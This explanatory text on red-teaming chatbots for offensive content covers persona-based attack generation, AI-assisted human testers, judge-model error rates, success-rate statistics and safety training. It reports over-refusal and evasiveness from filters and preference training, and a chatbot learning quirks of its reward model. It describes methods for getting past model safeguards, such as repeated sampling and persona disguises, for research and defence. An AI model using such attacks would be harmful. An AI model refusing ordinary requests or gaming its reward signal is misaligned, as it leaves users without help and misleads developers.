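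The researchers tested this on six models from three families. Their diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Method | Average success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Newly invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| One fixed everyday user, a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Newly invented everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

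The fixed historical revisionist persona succeeded most often, largely because it set requests in the past. But it disguised every request in much the same way, and its prompts were slightly less varied than those of the original method. When the software invented new experts instead, the prompts were more varied but succeeded somewhat less often. Inventing new everyday users also added variety but hardly improved the success rate.

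These figures need some caution. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the replies, so any blind spot it has could affect both steps. The diversity score compares words, so two versions of one idea can score as different if they have different settings. A low success rate for everyday personas may still be a good result, because a developer needs to know whether a model is safe with ordinary people as well as experts.

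### People and models working together

Developers can combine people and models in several ways. At OpenAI, people may write the first prompts, and a model then produces many variations. *PersonaTeaming* also tried closer cooperation, in which 11 practitioners wrote their own personas and edited the prompts that the software made from them.

All 11 practitioners were surprised by some of the prompts, even though they had written the personas. Several used the software's suggestions for ideas when they were stuck, without following them exactly. Practitioners who edited the prompts more also had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79. One made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. Human editing may have improved the prompts, but each edit could also have just been another try. Everyone used the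 persona tool last, after practising with two other methods, so we can't tell from the study how much the tool itself helped.

Most of the practitioners wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they did. One said that writing "I" felt too close and that they kept pulling back, whereas writing in the third person felt more like an experiment. Writing about an invented character may therefore make the work more productive and easier to bear, but the prompts may be less like what the tester would say.

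Park and colleagues ran a larger trial with 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. The students attacked a shopping assistant, so the trial covered problems such as unsafe product advice more than offensive content. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half worked alone first. The AI help included suggesting attacks, detecting failures and drafting reports.

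| Measure | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, out of all attempts | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

With help, the students succeeded more often and tried more kinds of attack. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way. Even the prompts that students wrote themselves worked 12.9% of the time when they had help, compared with 4.4% when they worked alone. The students may have learned from the suggestions.

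The suggestions could also narrow people's thinking. Twenty-four students said the software helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of, but six said it drew them towards its own style. Testers might avoid some of this by working alone first and seeing suggestions only when they get stuck.

The help with reporting looks more worrying. The software flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts as failures, but the researchers counted only 51 as successful. When the software flagged an attempt, students almost always chose the same failure category it had. They also submitted 150 of the 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI. In a campaign like this, human approval adds very little independent evidence. Testers should record their own verdict and reasons before they see the software's, and developers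 should treat an unedited report as the software's work.

### What people still find

None of these studies compared the failures that people and models found when given the same target and the same amount of time. Ganguli and colleagues said in 2022 that they planned such a comparison. Without one, claims about what only people can find rest on smaller pieces of evidence.

One practitioner in the *PersonaTeaming* study said that most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like members of the group talking. The South Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice against their own universities knew that prejudice from experience. A model can imitate someone from their background, but it may reproduce the outsider's version of the stereotype and miss the remarks that people in the group find hurtful.

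People can also notice problems that nobody told them to look for, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o imitated a user's voice. An attacker model that learns from a toxicity score wouldn't be trained to find such a failure, because the failure wouldn't affect the score. Giving the attacker a broader judge model would help, but somebody would still have to decide what the judge should detect.

People have blind spots too, such as the role-play attacks missing from Anthropic's data. A model can generate such attacks cheaply if someone tells it what to try. For example, a Tamil speaker might discover that a chatbot repeats a coded caste insult when a user asks about marriage. A model could then try the same idea in 200 other settings, such as school admissions or renting a flat. The Tamil speaker would still need to read some of the replies that the classifier passed as harmless, since the classifier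 may not detect the insult.

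## Judging the outputs and measuring success

After each attempt, someone must judge whether the output broke the content policy, and the choice of judge can change what a campaign appears to show. In Anthropic's 2022 campaign, Ganguli and colleagues measured success by the testers' own ratings and by the scores of a preference model. The testers' ratings showed no clear trend as models got larger. The preference model's scores showed that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger. But Anthropic had trained those models to raise this same score, so it is weaker evidence that they were harder to attack.

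### Testers and reviewers

A tester knows what she was trying to get, so she may recognise an insult that a stranger would miss. She also wants her attempt to have worked, so she may read too much into an ambiguous answer. Independent reviewers don't have that stake in the result, but they read the conversation without knowing its background.

Ganguli and colleagues checked how well the two agree. They took 1,000 conversations, half with a model prompted to behave well and half with one trained by RLHF, and had three reviewers rate each on the testers' scale from 0 to 4. They then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which measures how much a group of raters agree beyond what luck would produce:

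κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag one output in ten. If they flagged at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would usually say no. If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

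| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tester and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Tester and three reviewers | Yes or no (3 and above counts as yes) | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4, which partly explains the first figure. If the raters called about 35% of these conversations successful, as the testers did across the whole campaign, the yes-or-no figures mean that two raters picked at random agreed on roughly 77% of them, or 80% with the tester left out. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement, and it means that a different reviewer would have reversed many of the verdicts.

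Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess the same answers in six languages. One judge gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time on whether an answer to a request for advice was a refusal. Yet its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa, was 0.00. Almost every verdict was "no", so the agreement proved very little. A developer testing a well-behaved model will have the same problem and should publish the raw agreement alongside kappa.

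### Disagreement worth keeping

Xu and colleagues had testers guess how many people would find a reply unsafe, choosing from almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. The scale separates an insult that most people would object to from a remark that would trouble only a few.

Raters who judge how harmful others would find an output are guessing, and their guesses may understate real differences between people. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked raters how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it. On the first question, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. On the second, the chance was 53%.

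Measuring what share of people object to an output requires asking many people. If 30% of people would object to a remark, three randomly chosen raters will label it a failure by majority vote only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of cases, the final label doesn't show that anyone would object.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. With that many ratings, a developer can estimate the share of people who object to a prompt to within about ten percentage points. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm, where a policy most needs a clear line. Their traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The prompts' features explained 27%. The prompts ranged from innocent to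 plainly criminal, which left little room for raters' traits to matter. The raters also judged only requests, and may judge a model's answers differently.

Rastogi and colleagues collected 20 to 30 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs that testers had submitted as unsafe. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale like kappa's, partly because the researchers had picked images that had divided earlier reviewers. Reviewers trained in a safety policy and two safety classifiers had also judged these images. All three judged 307 of the 450 images submitted for bias (68%) to be safe, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. The larger and more varied group of raters often found harm in the bias images that all three had judged safe. Policy training makes reviewers more consistent, but it can also lead them to miss the same harms.

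Some raters disagree because they draw the line in different places, even when they read the words the same way. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied social media posts that had each been labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only between hateful and offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who split between hateful and offensive, at least half of the highlighted words were the same, which is hard to explain by careless reading.

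A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where all the labelers had agreed and 58% of the time on the rest. Training it on the proportion of votes for each label didn't help. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable guide to the correct label. More worryingly, the classifier was still 71% confident, on average, when it misclassified posts on the line between hateful and offensive.

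Developers should keep each rater's vote as well as the final label. They still have to decide what to do about a remark that 30% of raters find demeaning, but they can make that decision openly and change it later without paying for new ratings.

### What a success rate can tell you

Once the verdicts are in, the developer can work out the attack success rate. Twelve failures in 400 attempts is 3%. Another 400 attempts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. With no failures in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.)

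Small counts also make improvement hard to demonstrate. If a model fails 12 times in 400 attempts before a repair and 6 times in 400 afterward, its failure rate has halved, but a gap that large would turn up about one time in five even if the repair had done nothing.

Even if a model rarely produces abuse on any one try, someone who keeps trying can have a high chance of getting it. If each try has an independent 1% chance of producing abuse, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rate per try is more useful for judging the risk that an ordinary user is insulted by accident, while the rate over many tries is more useful for judging whether a person determined to get a racist poem will succeed.

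Real prompts differ in how likely they are to work, and this affects the success rate for a single try differently from the chance of at least one success in many tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a model's answers more random and sent it the same harmful requests repeatedly. The single-try rate stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose because more of the requests had a small chance of working. A developer that published only the single-try rate would miss this change.

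### When a model does the judging

Nobody can read every output of an automated campaign with 20,000 attempts, so a safety classifier or a judge model usually decides. Its mistakes change the success rate in a predictable way:

*r* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Here *r* is the reported rate, *t* the true rate, *c* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the reported rate far more than missed failures do. For example, if the true rate is 3% and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, the reported rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or about 7.6%. In 400 attempts, the judge would catch about 11 of the 12 failures and wrongly flag about 19 of the 388 acceptable outputs, so nearly two-thirds of the outputs it flagged would be acceptable.

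Judge models in recent studies raise false alarms more often than that. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, ran GPT-5-mini on about 7,800 texts that other models had written about particular groups, and compared its verdicts with existing human labels. It caught 92% of the texts labelled hateful and missed 270. It also flagged 748 of the texts labelled not hateful, or about 18%. TweetHate, an older classifier built for hate speech, did about as well overall, and 89% of the texts it flagged had been labelled hateful, compared with 82% for GPT-5-mini.

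*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, compared a judge model with people who labelled 500 replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe replies and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. It tended to flag harmless replies when the topic sounded dangerous.

The table applies these error rates to a campaign with a true failure rate of 3%.

| Judge | Failures caught | Acceptable outputs flagged | Reported rate | Flagged outputs that are real failures |
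|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 7.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini, Becker and colleagues | 92% | 18% | 20% | 14% |
| *SARSteer*'s judge | 98% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

GPT-5-mini would probably do better than its row suggests in a campaign against a well-behaved model, because Becker and colleagues' texts didn't include refusals, which are easy to recognise and would make up many of the acceptable outputs. But the row shows why a judge can look good on a test in which nearly half the texts are hateful and do badly where few are.

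The judge was also much better at detecting hate against some groups than others. Its F1 score was 95.9 out of 100 for texts about Christians but only 75.4 for texts about Asian people and 76.1 for texts about Black people. A developer using this judge to compare how often a model produces hate against each group could easily be measuring the judge's weaknesses instead.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people read 6,642 outputs that a judge model had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models. They found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and keep the one most likely to be judged harmful, so they select for the judge's mistakes. The paper also tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip. However, the first judge had already flagged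 every output in that set, so the obvious refusals were gone and the result describes hard cases. The requests also covered many kinds of harm besides abuse.

Other studies are more encouraging. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs from a test of models in South Asian languages, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs with a kappa of 0.64. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judge models' scores for final answers correlated at 0.82 with people's scores, slightly above the 0.78 between one person and another. That comparison used only 80 samples, and correlation doesn't detect a constant bias, such as scoring every answer one point too harshly.

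Vishnubhotla and colleagues found their judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in fields such as finance, and least reliable on cultural sensitivity. That weakness is a concern for offensive content, where the difficult cases often depend on culture. A sensible approach is to have a judge model sort the outputs, then have people read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

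### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people have checked enough of the judge's verdicts to estimate how often it errs, the developer can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that, in the symbols used above, comes to:

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

With the example judge, this turns the reported 7.6% back into 3%. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If the judge flags 3% of acceptable outputs instead of 5%, a reported 7.6% means a true rate of about 5.2%. If it flags 7%, the true rate is about 0.7%. People would have to check about 450 acceptable outputs to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points.

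*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that correcting a reported failure rate magnifies errors more when the judge is weak. The correction divides by the difference between the share of failures the judge catches and the share of acceptable outputs it flags, and for a weak judge that difference is close to zero. If a judge catches 60% of failures and flags 40% of acceptable outputs, the difference is 0.2, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected one. With a judge that weak, it is better to find another.

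### Why rates from different campaigns rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Many published comparisons measure different things. In one that they examined, Huang and colleagues reported that their method of getting past a model's safeguards succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival. The rival was allowed one answer per request, while the new method was allowed 392 and counted as a success if the best of them worked. Under that rule, a request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time.

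Simply repeating a request can succeed often enough to be mistaken for a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised, supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its outputs very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study that tried each request once had found a 31% success rate.

The requests may not test what they appear to. Some of those 160 were for things that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. Red-teaming for offensive content is especially prone to this problem because people disagree about what counts as a stereotype or as hate speech. Two developers can get different rates from identical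 outputs if only one of their policies allows crude jokes about politicians.

Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each model's outputs. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, it puts their failure rates at 46% and 60%. Becker and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 texts from each of nine models. The judge disagreed with people on 36% of the texts from OPT, an older Meta model, but on none of the texts from two recent OpenAI models.

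The wording of testers' instructions also shifts success rates, so a fair comparison between models needs the same instructions, requests, number of tries and content policy, and a separate check of the judge on each model. A developer testing two versions of its own model can meet all these conditions, but few campaigns run by different companies will.

A count of failures means little without the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (50%) are very different from 500 in 10 million (0.005%). It also warns that a rising count may come from wider testing or better detection. Suppose a developer finds 40 failures in an English-only campaign, then hires Tamil speakers for the next version and finds 25 in English and 45 in Tamil. The total has risen to 70, but if the English testing was the same both times, the model may well have improved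 in English, and the Tamil failures were probably there before. Regulators or journalists who praise whichever company reports the fewest failures give companies a reason not to widen their testing in this way.

### How bad, and how many different failures?

A success rate counts a mildly patronising remark and a threat of violence as one failure each. Severity scales are meant to fix this, but some of them measure something else. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers used five levels:

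1. an explicit refusal
2. an indirect refusal
3. partial compliance
4. compliance with reservations
5. full compliance

Responses rated level 3 or higher counted as harmful. This works reasonably well when every request is for something dangerous. For offensive content, the scale measures how fully the model complied, which is a poor guide to how badly it treated anyone. A model that readily writes a mild joke about accountants would get a 5, while one that insults the user's religion when refusing a request might get a 1.

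A better scale would describe the output itself, with worked examples at each level, and record separately whether the user had asked for abuse.

Raters also use scales differently. Some choose only the two ends, while others give almost everything a similar score. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether the outputs each rater scores higher are more likely to be real violations, and whether the rater's scores separate violations from acceptable outputs. The results depend on whether trained reviewers or other members of the public decide what a real violation is. A rater who gives every violation a 4 and everything else a 3 passes both checks, but a cut-off at 3 would count all of that person's ratings as violations. Developers should look at how each rater uses the scale before choosing a cut-off. They should also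 publish the number of outputs at each level, because an average would hide a handful of threats among hundreds of mild remarks.

Repetition also inflates the count. A template like the one some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused can generate hundreds of failures with the same cause.

Suppose 400 attempts produce 12 failures, eight from one template and four that resemble neither those eight nor each other. The developer should report 12 failures of five kinds and explain how it grouped them. Grouping failures by the kind of request that produced them is usually most useful to whoever has to repair the model.

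The one-off failures also roughly indicate how much the campaign has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about the share of failures whose kind has appeared only once. Here that share is four out of 12, or one in three, so the testers should keep looking. If all five kinds had turned up several times, more of the same testing would probably find little new, and the developer would do better to change the testers or the instructions.

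## Using the failures in safety training

To repair a model, the developer has to turn its failures into training examples. Suppose the tester who asked for hiring advice did get the model to demean older workers. Her first two questions got sensible answers about interviews. On the third turn she described a 58-year-old applicant, and the model replied that people of that age can't learn new software and would slow down a young team. The developer could use this conversation to train a filter, to teach a preference model which answers are worse, to write a better answer for the chatbot to imitate, or to generate more attacks of the same kind.

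### Preparing the conversation

Before a failure is used in training, someone has to check that the model broke a rule. Ahmad and colleagues report that after a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI works out which examples its existing policies cover. Where no policy applies, it has to decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour it wants from the model. If a policy bans insults based on race and religion but never mentions age, the developer should decide before training whether insults based on age are also banned, because otherwise the model will learn a rule that nobody has agreed on.

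The developer should then clean and label the conversation. If the tester used a colleague's real name, the developer should remove it. Only the third reply should be labelled "unsafe", because the first two gave good advice and labelling the whole conversation unsafe would teach the model to avoid them too. The developer should also record which group the third reply insulted, so it can check later whether any groups have no examples.

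Duplicate failures need careful pruning. Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 failures and 300 of them come from one template. If the developer keeps them all, 30% of the examples will teach the model about a single trick. But if those 300 copies name 40 different groups, keeping 20 at random leaves out at least half the groups. Keeping one copy per group would be better. Heavy pruning is normal in this work. *MTSA* (2025), a study of training models against multi-turn attacks, gathered 3,740 attack targets from five public collections and kept 2,073.

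The developer also sets some failures aside to test the repaired model, and adds acceptable conversations that resemble the bad ones. For example, an employer might ask how to teach new software to older staff, or a worker might ask how to answer an ageist remark. Without these conversations, a model could learn to treat any mention of age and work as dangerous.

### Training a filter

One fix is to train a safety classifier to catch the chatbot's bad replies, without changing the chatbot itself. The training examples include the hiring conversation through the third reply, labeled "unsafe", and the earlier replies, labeled "safe". With enough examples, the classifier learns to flag similar replies in conversations it hasn't seen.

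Xu and colleagues did this with conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots, which they published as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. It contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Raters found about 40% of the messages offensive, and bots had written a third of those, so the dataset has roughly 10,000 offensive bot messages. The researchers added these conversations to the older training data, which included the Wikipedia comments and the messages that Dinan and colleagues had collected. The table gives F1 scores for three classifiers of the same size.

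| Training data | New conversations with bots | Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data only | 60.7 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| Older data plus single messages from the new conversations | 78.3 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Older data plus the new conversations with their context | 80.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |

The new data raised the score on adversarial conversations from about 61 to 80.8. Most of the gain came from the examples of how people attack bots, since adding the earlier turns contributed only 2.5 points. Scores on the older tests fell slightly.

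The researchers then connected the classifier to their chatbot. Whenever it flagged the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. Three people judged each bot's replies in 180 adversarial conversations held out of training. To measure over-refusal, the researchers also counted how often each bot changed the subject when people chatted with it normally.

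| Bot | Acceptable replies under attack | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% | Does not apply |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier, older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on the new conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| Topic filter alone | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| New classifier and topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% |

With the new classifier, the bot gave acceptable replies more often under attack and interrupted ordinary conversations less. Under attack, 170 of its 180 replies were acceptable (94.4%), though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 97%. People who compared conversations preferred the protected bot 47% of the time and the unprotected one 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

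The 0.3% over-refusal rate is encouraging, but it probably underestimates over-refusal in many real uses. Small talk rarely comes near the classifier's boundary, whereas a question about age discrimination at work does immediately.

Changing the subject is also a poor way to fix offensive replies. In one test conversation, a user called old people gross. The unprotected bot agreed, while the bot with the new classifier offered to talk about Gary Numan. The second reply insults nobody, but it doesn't disagree with the user. A change of subject would also confuse an employer with a real question about a 58-year-old applicant.

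The classifier did not catch everything either. When asked for its least favourite country, the protected bot said that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

### When safety means not mentioning people

The topic filter in the table changed the subject whenever it detected politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, or sex and dating. It made the bot safer under attack, but people preferred the filtered bot to the unprotected one in only 37% of comparisons. The filter also affects users unevenly, since the bot may change the subject when someone mentions going to the mosque on Friday but not when someone mentions going fishing.

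Classifiers can do the same thing without anyone intending it. Xu and colleagues cite research by Sap and others showing that widely used hate-speech datasets link features of African American English with toxicity. A filter that learned this link would wrongly block text written by some of the people it is meant to protect.

Xu's team also trained a version of the chatbot to use as few gendered words as possible. In friendly conversation the rate of female words fell from 4.1% to 1.6%, and that of male words from 4.3% to 0.8%. People found this bot just as engaging, and an automatic classifier flagged its replies less often. But under attack 55.6% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary bot. The researchers suggest that such attacks may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender bias. Still, a bot that avoids mentioning women may not be hard to turn against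 them.

The labels can also miss offence to minority groups. Xu's team acknowledges this risk in its own work, which relied on English-speaking raters in the United States and used test examples on which several of them agreed. A classifier trained on majority labels would learn to treat content that offends those groups as acceptable.

### Building the filter's judgement into the chatbot

A separate filter takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to "bake in" safety. They ran a classifier over the chatbot's training conversations and, wherever it flagged a reply or the message before it, replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot on the edited conversations. This chatbot sees abuse during training and learns a way to respond to it, unlike one whose developer deletes offensive material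 from the training data.

Editing the training data with the researchers' earlier classifier raised the share of acceptable replies under attack from 55% to 75.6%. Using the same classifier as a separate filter raised it to 87.2%, so editing the data produced about two-thirds of the filter's benefit. The researchers didn't edit the data with the classifier trained on the new adversarial conversations, though that might have worked better.

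The weight the developer gives the edited examples largely determines how cautious the chatbot becomes. The table shows the results of different weights when the chatbot replied to Reddit discussions, which contain far more offensive language than small talk.

| Weight on edited examples | Replies that changed the subject | Replies that a classifier flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% |
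| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% |

The last version, which the researchers chose for their human tests, changed the subject in two-thirds of its replies to Reddit discussions, although the classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies there. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to offensive messages, but many were probably unnecessary. In friendly small talk, the same bot changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. A developer could truthfully publish either figure as the bot's rate of over-refusal, so developers should say what kind of conversation they measured.

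### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers train a filter to classify single replies as acceptable or not, and a preference model to pick the better of two replies. Suppose our tester got two answers from the model about the 58-year-old. Answer *A* was that people of that age can't learn. Answer *B* was to ask the applicant which programs they had used. She picked *A* as the more harmful, so the developer records *B* as the better reply.

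The preference model gives each answer a score, *s*. Training usually tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = −log *σ*(*s*(*B*) − *s*(*A*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The function *σ* turns the gap between the scores into a probability that *B* is the better answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If *B* scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If *B* scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly pushes *B*'s score up relative to the other answer's.

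The loss depends only on the gap between the scores. If both answers insult older workers, the milder one is preferred, and the model can't learn from the pair what a decent answer looks like.

The developer can use the finished preference model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to each message and the system keeps those with the highest scores. This requires no further training of the chatbot, but every reply takes several times as much computation. In RLHF, the developer does most of the computation in advance by training the chatbot to write high-scoring answers. As in the training of a model attacker, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from.

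### Anthropic's comparison

Ganguli and colleagues compared these methods in their 2022 campaign. They tested four types of model, each at 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Type of model | How it worked | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation showed it how to act as an assistant | The baseline |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless | Not significantly harder than the plain model |
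| Rejection sampling | It wrote 16 answers and the tester saw the two that scored as least harmful | Hardest overall, but often evasive |
| RLHF | Training rewarded answers with high preference scores | Harder as the models grew, by preference score |

The result for the prompted models surprised the researchers because the same examples had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggest fixed prompts may be less adversarial than people who can react to what the model writes.

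At the largest size, RLHF and rejection sampling had about the same average preference score. But both methods relied on such scores, and the testers' own ratings didn't confirm that the RLHF models improved with size. Neither method eliminated failures. In one conversation, a rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question at first and began to demur only as the conversation got worse.

Choosing the best of 16 answers could make a chatbot evasive. If one in ten of its answers is a vague "I'm not sure" and the preference model scores vague answers above all others, users would see a vague answer whenever at least one of the 16 is vague, which would happen about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

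Anthropic's preference models rewarded evasion because its crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful messages, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI*. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. If our tester had then asked how to write a fair job advertisement, the assistant might have refused that too.

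### Why picking the worse answer causes trouble

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes in more detail the data Anthropic used to train these models. The main collection had about 42,000 comparisons from red-teaming and 44,000 from people asking for ordinary help. Conversations tended to improve when people wanted help, because they chose the better answer at each turn, and got worse in red-teaming, where testers chose the worse one.

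In the hiring conversation, the tester's next message follows the claim that older people can't learn, so her later choices are between ways of continuing an abusive conversation. This gives the preference model little training data on what a good conversation would look like. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that other developers have people choose the better answer instead.

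A tester who follows that advice and always continues from the better answer can't find out how far the model will go once it has started insulting people. A developer could collect conversations that continue from the worse answer as well, and train mainly on those that continue from the better one.

The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A chatbot trained on such data can learn its quirks as well as people's actual preferences. To check for this, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the chatbot. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the chatbot higher scores than the other did, which suggests that the chatbot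 had started learning quirks specific to that model.

Anthropic later retrained its models roughly every week for about five weeks, using new conversations. All 22,000 comparisons collected in this period concerned helpfulness and none came from red-teaming, so the training against abuse relied on older attacks. RLHF made the assistant's language more positive about every racial and religious group the researchers tested, but it didn't remove the bias between groups.

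### Rewriting the answer

When every answer the model offers is bad, a preference model has nothing good to choose. The developer could pay people to write better answers, but Bai and colleagues had the model rewrite its own, following a short list of written principles that they called a constitution. They used the prompts that Anthropic's testers had already collected. For the hiring conversation, the process would go like this:

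1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the tester's message, and claims that older people can't learn.
2. The researchers ask it to criticise this answer according to a principle drawn at random from the list.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, then repeat both steps with other principles.
4. They train a model on the tester's message and the final answer.
5. This model writes pairs of answers to more of the testers' prompts, and an AI model chooses the one that better follows a principle.
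6. The researchers train a preference model on those choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

Rewritten answers were less harmful when the model was asked to criticize the original answer first than when it was asked to rewrite it directly. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. However, the researchers had told them to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and avoiding evasion was one of the method's aims.

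A developer can change a written principle without collecting thousands of new labels, and outsiders can read it. But the researchers chose their ten or so principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group of people should develop them in future. One of the published instructions is for the model to look for content that is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The list doesn't mention age, so the model would have to recognise the insult to older workers as harmful or unethical. If it classifies the remark as ordinary business advice, the insult will stay in the rewritten answer, which no person will have checked.

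OpenAI has also moved from labels towards written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of its earlier methods. One, rule-based rewards, breaks a policy into clauses and gives the model feedback on each. In the hiring example, one clause might cover whether the answer judges an applicant by age, and another whether it lectures the user.

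Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the policy. The developer gives a model the tester's message and the written policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce the same reasoning and answer from the message alone, so that it can apply the policy without being given the text.

### Rewarding help as well as safety

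Yuan's team wanted to fix a problem with training models to refuse. This training focuses on whether a request looks malicious, but a model can also give a harmful answer to an innocent request. For example, many employers could ask our tester's question about a 58-year-old applicant in good faith, so the model should answer it without the insult.

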